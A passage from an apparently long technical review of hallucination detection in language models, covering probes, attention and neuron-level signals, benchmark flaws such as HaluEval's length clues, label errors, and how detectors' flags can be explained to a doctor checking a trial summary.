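Truth may have a common signal even when probes transfer poorly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of true and false statement worked well on the other four. A probe trained on one form of deliberate lying had an AUROC of 0.28 on those statements, meaning it usually ranked false statements as more truthful than true ones. But a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. Varied training data therefore seems a sensible precaution, although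 a probe that does well on the datasets it was trained on may still fail on a new kind of question.

### Invented names in long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that score each token as the model writes. The probes target entities, such as people, places, dates and references, because entities have clear boundaries in the text and a detector can score them before the sentence ends.

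The researchers had five models write long answers to thousands of prompts on general topics, famous people, scientific references and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each entity as supported or not. Each token was given its entity's label, so every token in "born in 2002" would be labelled "hallucinated" even if only the last digits were wrong. Training therefore used every token at first, then gradually shifted to the highest-scoring token in each labelled span. An entity's final score is also the highest score among its tokens.

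Obeso and colleagues tested a linear probe, which leaves the language model unchanged, and a version with adapters, small sets of extra weights trained inside the model. These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test set | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
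| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH, worked solutions | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Token entropy is the entropy over possible next tokens. Probes outperform it most on long answers, and their results on the medical and mathematical tests are more impressive because the training data included neither set. On short answers, which method scores higher depends on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy scored 0.94 on TriviaQA and the linear probe scored 0.92.

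Detection is not yet reliable. When Obeso and colleagues set the threshold to flag 10 per cent of the supported entities in LongFact answers, the probe with adapters caught 72 per cent of the hallucinated ones. In an answer with 32 supported entities and eight hallucinated ones, it would catch about six of the eight and wrongly flag about three supported ones. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in Claude's labels. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84 per cent of them. In a separate test with errors planted in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81 per cent of the errors but also flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged entities.

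Adapters can also change what the model writes. With a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities, the adapter version for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.89 on LongFact, compared with 0.85 for the linear probe, and the model's general knowledge scores held up. (*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses similar probes as a source of rewards for training.)

Detecting errors in long answers requires probes trained on long text. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on it, while probes trained on long text lost less than 0.05 on short answers. The method focuses on entities, so it isn't designed to catch false claims that link real ones. For example, "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" contains a real person, prize and date, but her 1911 prize was in chemistry. The labelling sometimes captured such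 errors by marking a whole phrase.

### Whether the model used its document

When the model has a source, its activations can help show whether it drew on that source. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, and each head assigns its own weights to the earlier tokens. *Lookback Lens* (2024) compares the weight a head gives to the input with the weight it gives to the answer written so far. *LEMON* (2026) sets out the calculation. For each head and each new token, $\bar{A}_p$ is the average weight on a token of the input, and $\bar{A}_r$ is the average weight on a token of the earlier answer. The ratio is

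$$\frac{\bar{A}_p}{\bar{A}_p + \bar{A}_r}$$

If the input has 100 tokens and the model has written ten, a head that puts 80 per cent of its attention weight on the input gives an average of 0.008 to each input token and 0.02 to each generated token. The ratio is the input average divided by the sum of the two averages, which is 0.29. If the input's share falls to 40 per cent, the averages become 0.004 and 0.06, and the ratio falls to 0.06. A classifier takes the ratios from all the heads and learns which patterns tend to accompany unsupported text.

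A low ratio suggests that the model was continuing its own text instead of using the document, which could plausibly explain the invented prize in the trial summary. It is a less plausible explanation for the 28 per cent, because a model could attend heavily to "18 per cent" in the source and still write "28", and the ratio would look normal. Yamada and Arase's span detector had a similar difficulty with contradictions.

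*ReDeEP* (2024) adds a measure of the model's memory. Besides attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's hidden state separately and seems to supply much of the knowledge learned in training. The paper attributes hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation to too small a contribution from the heads that copy from the retrieved passages, combined with too large a contribution from certain feed-forward blocks. Measuring both describes the failure more fully than measuring attention alone, but a large contribution from memory isn't always an error, since the remembered fact may agree with the passage.

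*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) works backwards from each word of the answer to estimate how much every earlier token contributed to it. Linking words such as "of" depended mostly on the same sentence, while content words also depended on distant parts of the text. Hallucinated content words depended mostly on the same sentence too, as if the model had filled them in from its grammar. A reader could use these estimates to see which part of the source, if any, contributed to a figure in the answer.

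### Features for known and unknown entities

A probe finds a pattern that accompanies errors, but the pattern may have no part in causing them. To test for a cause, researchers change the activations and compare the new answers with the old ones. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j + b$$

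Here $d_j$ is a direction, $a_j(x)$ is its strength in the hidden state $x$, and most strengths are zero. Each direction with its strength is called a feature, and researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts on which it is active.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group but not the other for all four types of entity. One feature responded to names such as LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another responded to the made-up names Wilson Brown and "Turquoise Submarine".

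In the chat model with 2 billion parameters, the researchers steered the answers by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_j$$

On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent a fact about Wilson Brown. Steering with random features served as a control. The vectors added to strengthen features were about twice the usual size of the hidden state. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

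The study also traced part of the mechanism. Some attention heads normally move facts about the entity from its name to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. The "unknown" feature reduced these heads' attention to the name.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. A circuit (a set of connected features) that leads to "I don't know" is active by default, and features for known entities switch it off. Lindsey and colleagues propose that many hallucinations occur when these features switch the circuit off by mistake. If the doctor asks about a famous trial, for example, the trial's name could be familiar enough to turn off the refusal even though the model never learned the figure.

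These accounts explain why a model answers when it should decline, but not why it outputs 28 instead of 8 or 40, and the interventions don't supply the right answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), steering Gemma 2 2B towards refusal turned up to 87 per cent of its wrong answers into refusals. The evidence on Llama 3.2 3B was weak, partly because the model already declined so often that only 12 wrong answers were available. Roy and colleagues steered their seven models along the direction a probe had learned, but this didn't correct the hallucinations in any of them.

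An intervention can also show that a signal has the opposite effect from the one it seems to have. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that becomes active just before unsupported numbers and dates. Strengthening it made the example outputs more faithful to the source, whereas it should have produced more errors if the feature caused them. The feature therefore seems to work as a warning. Other features in the study become active only during or after an error, so they can help detect it but come too late to prevent it.

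### H-neurons

A neuron in a feed-forward block is one of the numbers the block computes on the way to its output. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons associated with hallucination. They asked a model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly. They measured the size of each neuron's contribution relative to the block's whole output while the model wrote the answer. They fitted a logistic regression to these measurements, with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-neurons".

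In six models, H-neurons made up 0.01 to 0.35 of every thousand neurons. Classifiers that used them were right about 70 to 84 per cent of trivia answers, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The H-neuron classifiers also worked on other factual questions. On questions about things that don't exist, their accuracy ranged from 97 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, and random neurons did better in the 8B model.

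Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, give up a correct answer when challenged and comply with harmful requests. Suppressing the neurons generally had the opposite effect. The researchers conclude that H-neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when the response is inaccurate or unsafe. The same neurons also predicted errors in the base models, before any chat training, so they probably arise in pre-training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing them is not enough to control hallucination.

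A replication supports the detection result but weakens the causal one. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. On Gemma, classifiers using four to nine H-neurons had AUROCs of 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions from web searches. Suppressing the H-neurons lowered Gemma's trivia accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, a statistically significant drop. Accuracy should rise if the neurons' main effect is to produce false answers. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so more refusals could explain the drop, which would fit the over-compliance account. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2 per cent, so about 1 point of the 2.4-point drop was specific to H-neurons. In the medical model, suppressing H-neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

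The particular neurons also matter less than the name suggests. Many neurons carry nearly the same signal, and the penalty tends to keep one from each group of similar neurons more or less arbitrarily. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma, 19 were strongly correlated with a neuron that the method left out. Refitting the classifier on resampled data often selected different neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three datasets. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) likewise found different neurons for different subject areas, and some classifiers scored below chance outside their own area. It warns that suppressing the wrong neurons could do harm, but it did not test this.

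### What the doctor could learn

Suppose a probe gives the chatbot's "28" a score of 0.9. A high-fidelity explanation would be that the activations at this word resemble those recorded with earlier wrong answers. The doctor would know which figure to look up, but not what it should be or why the model got it wrong. A probe that scores the whole answer wouldn't identify the figure.

Interventions support stronger claims, such as that the model would have declined to answer if a certain feature had been more active. But an average effect over 100 questions doesn't establish what caused a particular answer. Someone would have to repeat the intervention on the doctor's question, with random features as a control. Even then, the result would help a developer more than the doctor, who needs the trial account to see that the correct figure is 18.

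### Access to the activations

Most users of commercial chatbots receive only text, so they can't run a probe on the model that generated it. The company that runs the model could run one and show users the scores. Anyone else who wants to use a probe needs a model with published weights.

One way round this is to pass the finished text through a different, open model and probe that model's activations. Obeso and colleagues found that this usually lowered a probe's AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. *Grounding Probes* (2026) applied the idea to RAGTruth, the collection of answers written from documents. Its probe had an F1 of 0.76 on whole answers, compared with 0.79 for a separate detector. The probe's F1 fell to 0.40 on the two models that hallucinated in only about 10 per cent of their answers. Each probe works with only one reading model, so changing that model requires recording new activations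 and training again. The recording takes less than an hour on a single data-centre chip.

A probe on a second model can't show why the first one made an error, because it never reads the first model's activations. Its accuracy also depends on what the second model has learned. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, every probe did worse on text from larger models, possibly because the smaller models had not learned enough to recognise correct but obscure facts.

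## Measuring whether a detector works

A hospital that wants to screen trial summaries for its doctors needs to test a detector on its own summaries rather than rely on the published score, which was measured on other models and texts, using other people's labels. Knowing how a fair test works also helps in reading published results, some of which depend heavily on answer length or faulty labels.

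### How to run a fair test

The hospital should start with a random sample of summaries that its system wrote for real requests. Picking suspicious ones would turn up more errors per hour of labelling but would distort the measured error rate. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, found hallucinations in 19.5 per cent of 5,000 ChatGPT responses. They kept only the queries whose three sampled responses differed most, so the figure probably overstates the rate on ordinary queries.

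Two people should then label every claim without seeing the detector's verdict or each other's labels. For example, *PremiseCheck* (2026) checks statements in peer reviews, and two of its authors sorted 178 faulty review comments into factual errors, matters of judgement and unclear cases. They read the comments in different random orders, under instructions not to discuss them until both had finished. They disagreed on 38 comments, and in 21 of those cases one of them had chosen "unclear".

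The raw rate of agreement can mislead when errors are rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 50 of 1,000 claims as false, but only 25 of these are the same claims. They still agree on 95 per cent of the claims. Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e = 0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905$, so kappa is only 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

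The next step is to divide the labelled summaries into one set for choosing the threshold and another for scoring. A threshold chosen on the scoring set would partly fit chance features of that set and make the detector look better than it is. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) chose thresholds on 1,000 examples per task and scored their detectors on 2,000 others. They also resampled the scoring set 2,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in each AUROC, which was about ±0.02.

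A detector needs a separate score for each task. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Chundru and Biswas, 2026) reports an overall F1 of 0.915 for a detector that scores 0.97 on question answering but 0.82 on dialogue. A hospital that relied on the overall figure when choosing a detector for a chatbot would overestimate how well it works.

Finally, the detector should beat trivial rules, such as flagging everything or flagging the longest answers. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested such rules on three sets of questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. For Mistral, length also beat average word probability, which had an AUROC of 0.635. Length can be a sign of hallucination,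 since a model that doesn't know the answer may ramble, but measuring it doesn't require an elaborate detector.

### When errors are rare

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 claims in the hospital's sample are false. The detector has a recall of 80 per cent, so it catches 40 of them. Its false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, so it also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 supported claims. Of its 135 flags, 40 are right, which is a precision of about 30 per cent.

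If $\pi$ is the share of claims that are false, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The same detector looks very different as the share of false claims changes.

| False claims per 1,000 | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 400 | 89% | 0.84 |
| 200 | 240 | 160 | 67% | 0.73 |
| 50 | 135 | 40 | 30% | 0.43 |
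| 10 | 107 | 8 | 7% | 0.14 |

AUROC would be the same in every row, because it depends only on how the detector ranks false claims against supported ones. A high AUROC on a benchmark where half the answers are false doesn't mean most flags will be right in use. The detector may still be useful. With 50 false claims, the doctors would check 135 claims instead of 1,000 and find four-fifths of the errors, and only 1.2 per cent of the unflagged claims would be false.

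The rarity of errors also affects the choice of threshold. Faujdar and Kadvani chose thresholds that maximised recall minus the false-alarm rate, a common rule that ignores how rare errors are. In the hospital's case, this difference is 0.70. A stricter threshold with 60 per cent recall and 2 per cent false alarms would score only 0.58, so it would not be chosen under this rule. But doctors with time for only 50 checks would surely prefer it, because it would raise 49 flags, 30 of them correct.

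In the tests reported in *HalluScan* (2026), 93 per cent of answers to scientific questions contained hallucinations, compared with 2.5 per cent of answers to common-sense questions. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.96 on the scientific questions and 0.05 on the common-sense ones. Thresholds chosen where hallucinations were common had an F1 of 0.06 on the common-sense questions. That set had only five hallucinations among its 200 answers, so catching one more would raise recall by 20 percentage points.

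Even 50 false claims give only a rough estimate of recall. If the detector catches 40 of them, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 69 to 91 per cent. Halving its width would take about 200 false claims, which means labelling 4,000 claims in all. The labelling work is the main argument for synthetic errors. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) inserts controlled errors into true text, so the location of each error is known. Such tests are good for finding which kinds of error a detector misses. A hospital can't use them to estimate what share of its flags will be right, and the false text may also contain clues that natural errors lack.

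### HaluEval and the clues in its answers

Li and colleagues' benchmark, HaluEval, has this problem. Besides 5,000 human-labelled responses, it has 10,000 examples each for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. The correct texts come from existing datasets, and ChatGPT wrote a false counterpart to each. For question answering, ChatGPT received a passage, a question and the right answer, with instructions to write a plausible but wrong answer. It wrote two and then selected the more plausible one.

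The prompt's example changes "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70", but most pairs are less closely matched in length. *Chainpoll* (2023) found that the false answers averaged 66 characters and the true ones 14, and that 90 per cent of the true answers were under 25 characters, compared with 5 per cent of the false ones. A rule that flagged every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore be right about 92 per cent of the time, with an F1 of about 0.93. When Li and colleagues had ChatGPT judge the answers, it was right 62.6 per cent of the time. Their prompt allowed a false answer to be about five words longer than the right one, so the false alternative to a one-word answer such as "Conservative" could be about six words long.

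In September 2026, Chundru and Biswas used HaluEval to test how much a detector needs the source. They trained DeBERTa, a small classifier, on 21,000 examples and tested it on 4,500 others. Then they removed the source from the test examples and ran the classifier again without retraining it.

| Task | F1 with source | F1 without source |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
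| Summarisation | 0.96 | 0.73 |

A detector that does almost as well without the passage can hardly be relying on it to check answers. Chundru and Biswas suggest that the false answers contain names and numbers that look implausible given the question. Some probably do, but the length rule scores nearly as well, so length and ChatGPT's style are at least as likely an explanation. They also take the overall drop from 0.91 to 0.82 as confirmation that the classifier reasons about entailment, but the question-answering result gives little support for that.

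The summarisation result is better evidence that the classifier used the source. Without it, the F1 of 0.73 is not far above the 0.67 that flagging every summary would score on a balanced set. But the summaries may still contain clues, because a classifier trained without sources might learn to use them. (The figure of 0.96 also needs some caution. The paper gives an accuracy of 0.94 for summaries, and on a balanced set that accuracy allows an F1 of at most about 0.94.)

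Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, argues that text written on instruction carries traces of the instruction, so a detector's benchmark score partly reflects how well it detects those traces rather than the errors. Marín instead had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory, and kept each wrong answer within 20 per cent of the right answer's length so that detectors couldn't use length as a clue. But all the answers came from one person, whose guesses may not resemble a language model's errors.

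### Why two studies rank the tasks differently

In June 2026, Faujdar and Kadvani also used HaluEval to test methods that run on a laptop. Their best AUROCs were 0.873 for question answering, 0.749 for dialogue and 0.574 for summarisation. Summarisation was therefore hardest for them, while dialogue was hardest for Chundru and Biswas. The choice of measure doesn't explain this difference, because Chundru and Biswas's AUROC was also lowest for dialogue (0.944, against 0.996 for question answering and 0.988 for summarisation).

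Part of the explanation is how much of the source the detectors were given. Faujdar and Kadvani gave their entailment classifier only the first 800 characters of each article, while half of the articles were longer than 3,458 characters, so the classifier often had no way to find the altered fact. When they split each article into pieces and compared every sentence of the summary with every piece, its AUROC on summaries rose from 0.567 to 0.683, but this took about twenty times the computation.

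That is still below the result for dialogue, so training probably explains much of the rest. None of the laptop methods had been trained on HaluEval, whereas the classifier in the September study had been trained on thousands of ChatGPT's false texts. Its AUROC across all tasks was 0.650 before training and 0.977 after. Training could have taught it to compare a summary with its source, to recognise ChatGPT's alterations, or both, and neither study distinguishes between these possibilities.

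HaluEval's clues also affect methods that were never trained on it. Faujdar and Kadvani expected false answers to overlap more with the source than true ones, so they counted overlap as a sign of hallucination. Used this way, ROUGE-L, a score for the words two texts share in the same order, had an AUROC of 0.817 on question answering. Length is again the likely reason, since a one-word answer can share very little with a passage. Their best method combines an entailment classifier, which scored 0.795 alone, with another similarity score, where they again counted higher similarity as a sign of hallucination. Flagging text because it resembles its source could easily do harm on real answers.

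### Wrong labels and unclear claims

Human labels also contain errors. Seo and colleagues had four language models judge 1,749 examples from their 14 datasets. They kept the cases where a model contradicted the human label and three automatic judges accepted its reasoning. Two people then reviewed each of these 344 cases. The original label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous.

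About 38 per cent of the ambiguous cases lacked necessary context, and 30 per cent had wording with more than one reasonable meaning. Others depended on outside knowledge, such as whether "Red Devils" means Manchester United, or on rounding. If the trial summary said that weekly dosing cut relapses "by about a fifth", careful annotators could disagree about whether a figure of 18 per cent supports that claim.

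Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases moved MiniCheck, a small trained checker, from second place to fifth, behind several larger models. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their 16 per cent rate of faulty or ambiguous examples to the full datasets, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the examples. The cleaning may also have favoured general language models over MiniCheck, since people reviewed only labels that differed from general models' verdicts. The ranking excluded the four models used to select those labels, but similar models may give similar verdicts.

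Label errors distort a detector's scores more when hallucinations are rare. If the hospital's annotators wrongly mark 2 per cent of the 950 supported claims as false, their list of false claims grows from 50 to 69. A perfect detector would flag only the 50 claims that are actually false, so its recall would appear to be 72 per cent. The hospital should therefore recheck claims where the detector and the labels disagree, and a random sample where they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements would mean that every correction favoured the detector. Ambiguous claims should go in a separate group, with scores reported both with and without them.

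### Scoring answers by shared words

Many studies of question answering avoid human labelling by comparing each answer with a reference answer, often using ROUGE-L. If the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order has $L$ words, and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

A common rule counts an answer as a hallucination if its word overlap with the reference answer scores below 0.3. If the reference is "18 per cent", the wrong answer "28 per cent" shares two of its three words and scores 0.67, so it passes. The correct answer "In the Danish trial, which enrolled 412 adults and had two withdrawals, weekly dosing cut relapses by 18 per cent" scores 0.26 because it has 20 words, so it counts as a hallucination.

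Janiak and colleagues had three people label 200 of Mistral's answers, including many on which ROUGE-L disagreed with GPT-4o-mini, a language model used as a judge. Only 40 per cent of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as hallucinations really were, compared with 74 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Each found 96 per cent of the hallucinations. Disputed answers are harder to judge than average, so both methods would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

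Faulty labels can make a detector look much better than it is. On questions from Google searches, average word probability had an AUROC of 0.852 for Mistral when ROUGE-L labelled the answers and 0.584 when GPT-4o-mini did. (Janiak and colleagues report a drop of 45.9 per cent because they divide by the lower score. Dividing by the higher one gives 31 per cent.) The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. For Llama, both methods' average scores across the three question sets hardly changed, so the size of the distortion depends on the model.

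Length explains much of the distortion. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that answers of more than 100 tokens always had ROUGE-L scores below 0.3, however accurate they were. Some detectors also give longer answers higher scores. EigenScore, which measures how much a model's activations vary across repeated answers, correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Such a detector can agree with ROUGE-L's labels just because both respond to length. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times raised one AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964, although this added no information.

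A language model is a better judge than ROUGE-L here, but it needs clear instructions. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, but a model that declines to answer hasn't stated anything as fact, so a fair test would report refusals separately.

### New subjects and newer models

Like probes, classifiers that read only the text may fail on a new subject. Chundru and Biswas tested their HaluEval classifier on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims, and found an AUROC of 0.515, an accuracy of 0.349 and an F1 of 0.517. Flagging all 106 test claims would give exactly the same accuracy and F1 if 37 were false. A classifier trained on biomedical papers and then on 484 SciFact examples had an AUROC of 0.808.

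A detector can also do much worse on a new dataset when both datasets are medical. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) trained detectors for the medical model BioMistral-7B on four datasets. The detector trained on the artificially generated questions from PubMedQA, a set based on research abstracts, scored 0.954 on that dataset. It scored 0.737 on the labelled part of PubMedQA, and 0.499 and 0.474 on two sets of medical exam questions.

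A detector that reads one language model's activations can fail on another model. *CHORD* (2026) trained three such detectors on each of three models with about 8 billion parameters, and their performance fell to nearly chance on the other models. This is unsurprising, since developers train the models separately and a given number in the activations need not mean the same thing in each.

Detectors that use output probabilities can transfer better. The detector in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) beat an earlier trained method in 17 of 18 transfers between open models on the same dataset. But when both the model and the dataset changed, it did no better on average than the new model's own confidence. Only one of the datasets supplied source passages, so either the questions or the presence of a source could explain this result. Any transferred detector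 should have to beat the new model's confidence as a baseline.

The hospital should also label a fresh sample whenever it changes its language model, even if the detector's recall and false-alarm rate seem likely to stay the same. If a better model made 25 false claims per 1,000 instead of 50, the same detector would raise about 118 flags, and only 20 of them would be right.

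## Producing an explanation of a detection

In the hospital example, 95 of the detector's 135 flags were wrong, so a doctor who receives a flag has to decide whether to correct the summary or ignore the warning. An explanation can help if it gives the doctor something to check.

### One error in four forms

The table shows four ways to explain the flag on "cut relapses by 28 per cent".

| Form | What the doctor sees |
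|---|---|
| Highlight with the source sentence | Summary: "cut relapses by **28 per cent**". Source: "Weekly dosing cut relapses by **18 per cent**." |
| Entailment map | A grid of scores, with a contradiction score of 0.95 where this claim meets the source's second sentence |
| Graph comparison | Summary: trial → cut relapses by → 28 per cent. Source: trial → cut relapses by → 18 per cent |
| Written reason | "The summary gives the reduction in relapses as 28 per cent, but the source gives 18 per cent." |

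All four explain why the text is wrong, but they differ in how well they explain why the detector flagged it. A map or a graph does this only to the extent that the detector based its verdict on the scores or links shown. A highlight does it only if the detector used the sentence shown beside it. Many span detectors mark words without naming a source sentence, so another program has to find one afterwards. A language model writes the written reason, and readers can't tell from the wording whether it matches what the detector computed. None of the four explains why the model wrote 28 in the first place.

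The invented prize is harder to explain because nothing in the source contradicts it. The highlight can't be paired with a source sentence, the map shows only that no sentence entails the claim, and the graph has a link with no counterpart in the source. A written reason can at least describe what the source covers.

### Entailment maps

*Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents HaluMap, which compares every segment of a source with every segment of the output. A segment can be a paragraph, a sentence or a clause. For each pair, an entailment classifier gives the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neither, which add up to 1. The contradiction map for the trial summary might look like this, with invented scores.

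| Source sentence | 412 adults in Denmark | Relapses cut by 28 per cent | No participant withdrew | Author won a prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 412 adults in Denmark | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Weekly dosing cut relapses by 18 per cent | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Two participants withdrew | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The doctor can use the two high scores to find the sentences that conflict. The 0.30 is a mistake that a classifier might make because one sentence mentions 412 people and the other mentions two. HaluMap reduces such mistakes by comparing the source with itself, on the assumption that a document rarely contradicts itself. Suppose "Two participants withdrew" has a contradiction score of 0.30 with the source's first sentence and 0 with the second sentence and with itself. HaluMap subtracts the average, 0.10, from the whole row. The false contradiction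 falls to 0.20 and the real one to 0.87.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a correct summary of a news report on the Germanwings air crash. The classifier classified one sentence in the report, a psychologist's remark about rage turned inward, as contradicting many others. The remark produced high scores in the original map, but almost no contradiction remained after the correction.

HaluMap scores a whole summary by averaging the highest entailment score in each column. If these were 0.98, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, the summary would score 0.27. On five summarisation datasets from the SummaC benchmark, its balanced accuracy averaged 75.8 per cent, or 74.4 without the correction. SummaC's own method, which also averages the highest entailment scores, had 70.7. On ten of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, HaluMap averaged 69.6, behind a small version of MiniCheck at 74.7. HaluMap needs no training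 for the task, so it could still suit someone who has no labelled examples.

These results use entailment scores, but the example maps in the paper mostly display contradiction. The prize lowers the summary's average entailment, but its column in the contradiction map is almost empty, so a doctor looking at that map would see no reason for this part of the verdict. Showing the entailment scores as well would solve the problem. Chen and colleagues also tried basing the verdict on the highest contradiction score, which did nearly as well on SummaC (74.9) but would miss an error like the prize.

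The paper assesses the maps themselves only through examples, so it offers no evidence that they help readers. The maps can also become large. A map for a 100-sentence report and a five-sentence summary has 500 cells, and most readers would need only the few that determined the verdict.

### Graphs and contrasting facts

*KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares texts by converting them to knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts such as "trial → enrolled → 412 adults". A language model extracts one graph from the output and another from the source. If there is no source, the program builds the second graph from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from short descriptions in Wikidata and Wikipedia. It keeps the facts closest to those in the output and gives the same label to terms with similar meanings, such as "Paris" and "capital of France".

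The program then measures how similar the graphs are with a function called a graph kernel. The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel starts by counting the labels that the graphs share. It then replaces each label with a combination of that label and its neighbours' labels and counts again, repeating this step five times. If $\phi(G)$ lists how often each label occurs in graph $G$ over all the counts, the usual way to scale the similarity between 0 and 1 is

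$$\frac{\langle \phi(G_1), \phi(G_2) \rangle}{\sqrt{\langle \phi(G_1), \phi(G_1) \rangle \, \langle \phi(G_2), \phi(G_2) \rangle}}$$

Suppose one graph links "trial" to "412 adults", "Denmark" and "28 per cent", and the other is identical except that it has "18 per cent". If we ignore the wording of the links, the graphs share three of their four labels in the first count. In the second count they share two, because the label for "trial" now includes the percentage. From the third count on they share none, because the difference has spread to every label. Over the six counts, they share five labels out of 24, for a similarity of 0.21.

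The program would flag this summary at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.15. Haskins and Adams used 0.5 for one summarisation dataset, QAGS-C, and 0.15 for another, SummEval. They chose each threshold to give the best balanced accuracy, apparently on the same data they used for scoring, so the results probably overstate the method's accuracy.

A separate step produces the explanation. The program looks for pairs of facts that agree in two of their three parts and differ in the third, such as the two percentages. It works out which links to remove and add, and a language model describes the changes in a paragraph. The explanation is contrastive, meaning it also gives the fact that would have made the statement correct. Haskins and Adams cite evidence that people prefer contrastive explanations.

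In this step, the program compares meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, so it could treat "18 per cent" and "28 per cent" as nearly the same. It also has no contrasting fact to show for the claim about the prize, because no fact in the source shares two parts with that claim. The explanation gives only part of the reason for the flag, because the flag comes from the kernel while the explanation comes from matching pairs.

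KEA Explain had a balanced accuracy of 0.761 on SummEval and 0.711 on QAGS-C. The best competing method, which checks facts one at a time with a trained entailment model, averaged 0.787 over the two. KEA Explain's precision on SummEval was only 0.276, so nearly three-quarters of the summaries it flagged were consistent with their source according to the human ratings. It did worse on GPT-3's passages about people, where it used Wikidata. Its balanced accuracy there was 0.523, close to chance. Its F1 was 0.841, about what flagging every sentence would score, because 73 per cent of the sentences were hallucinated. Haskins and Adams suspect that Wikidata lacks many of the more obscure facts.

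The explanations also got worse as the hallucinations got slighter. Haskins and Adams took 20 SummEval summaries that people had rated low for consistency, and scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on detail, completeness, accuracy and trustworthiness.

| Human rating of the summary's consistency | Average rating of the explanation |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (most serious hallucinations) | 4.85 |
| 1 to 2 | 4.15 |
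| 2 to 3 (slightest hallucinations) | 3.15 |

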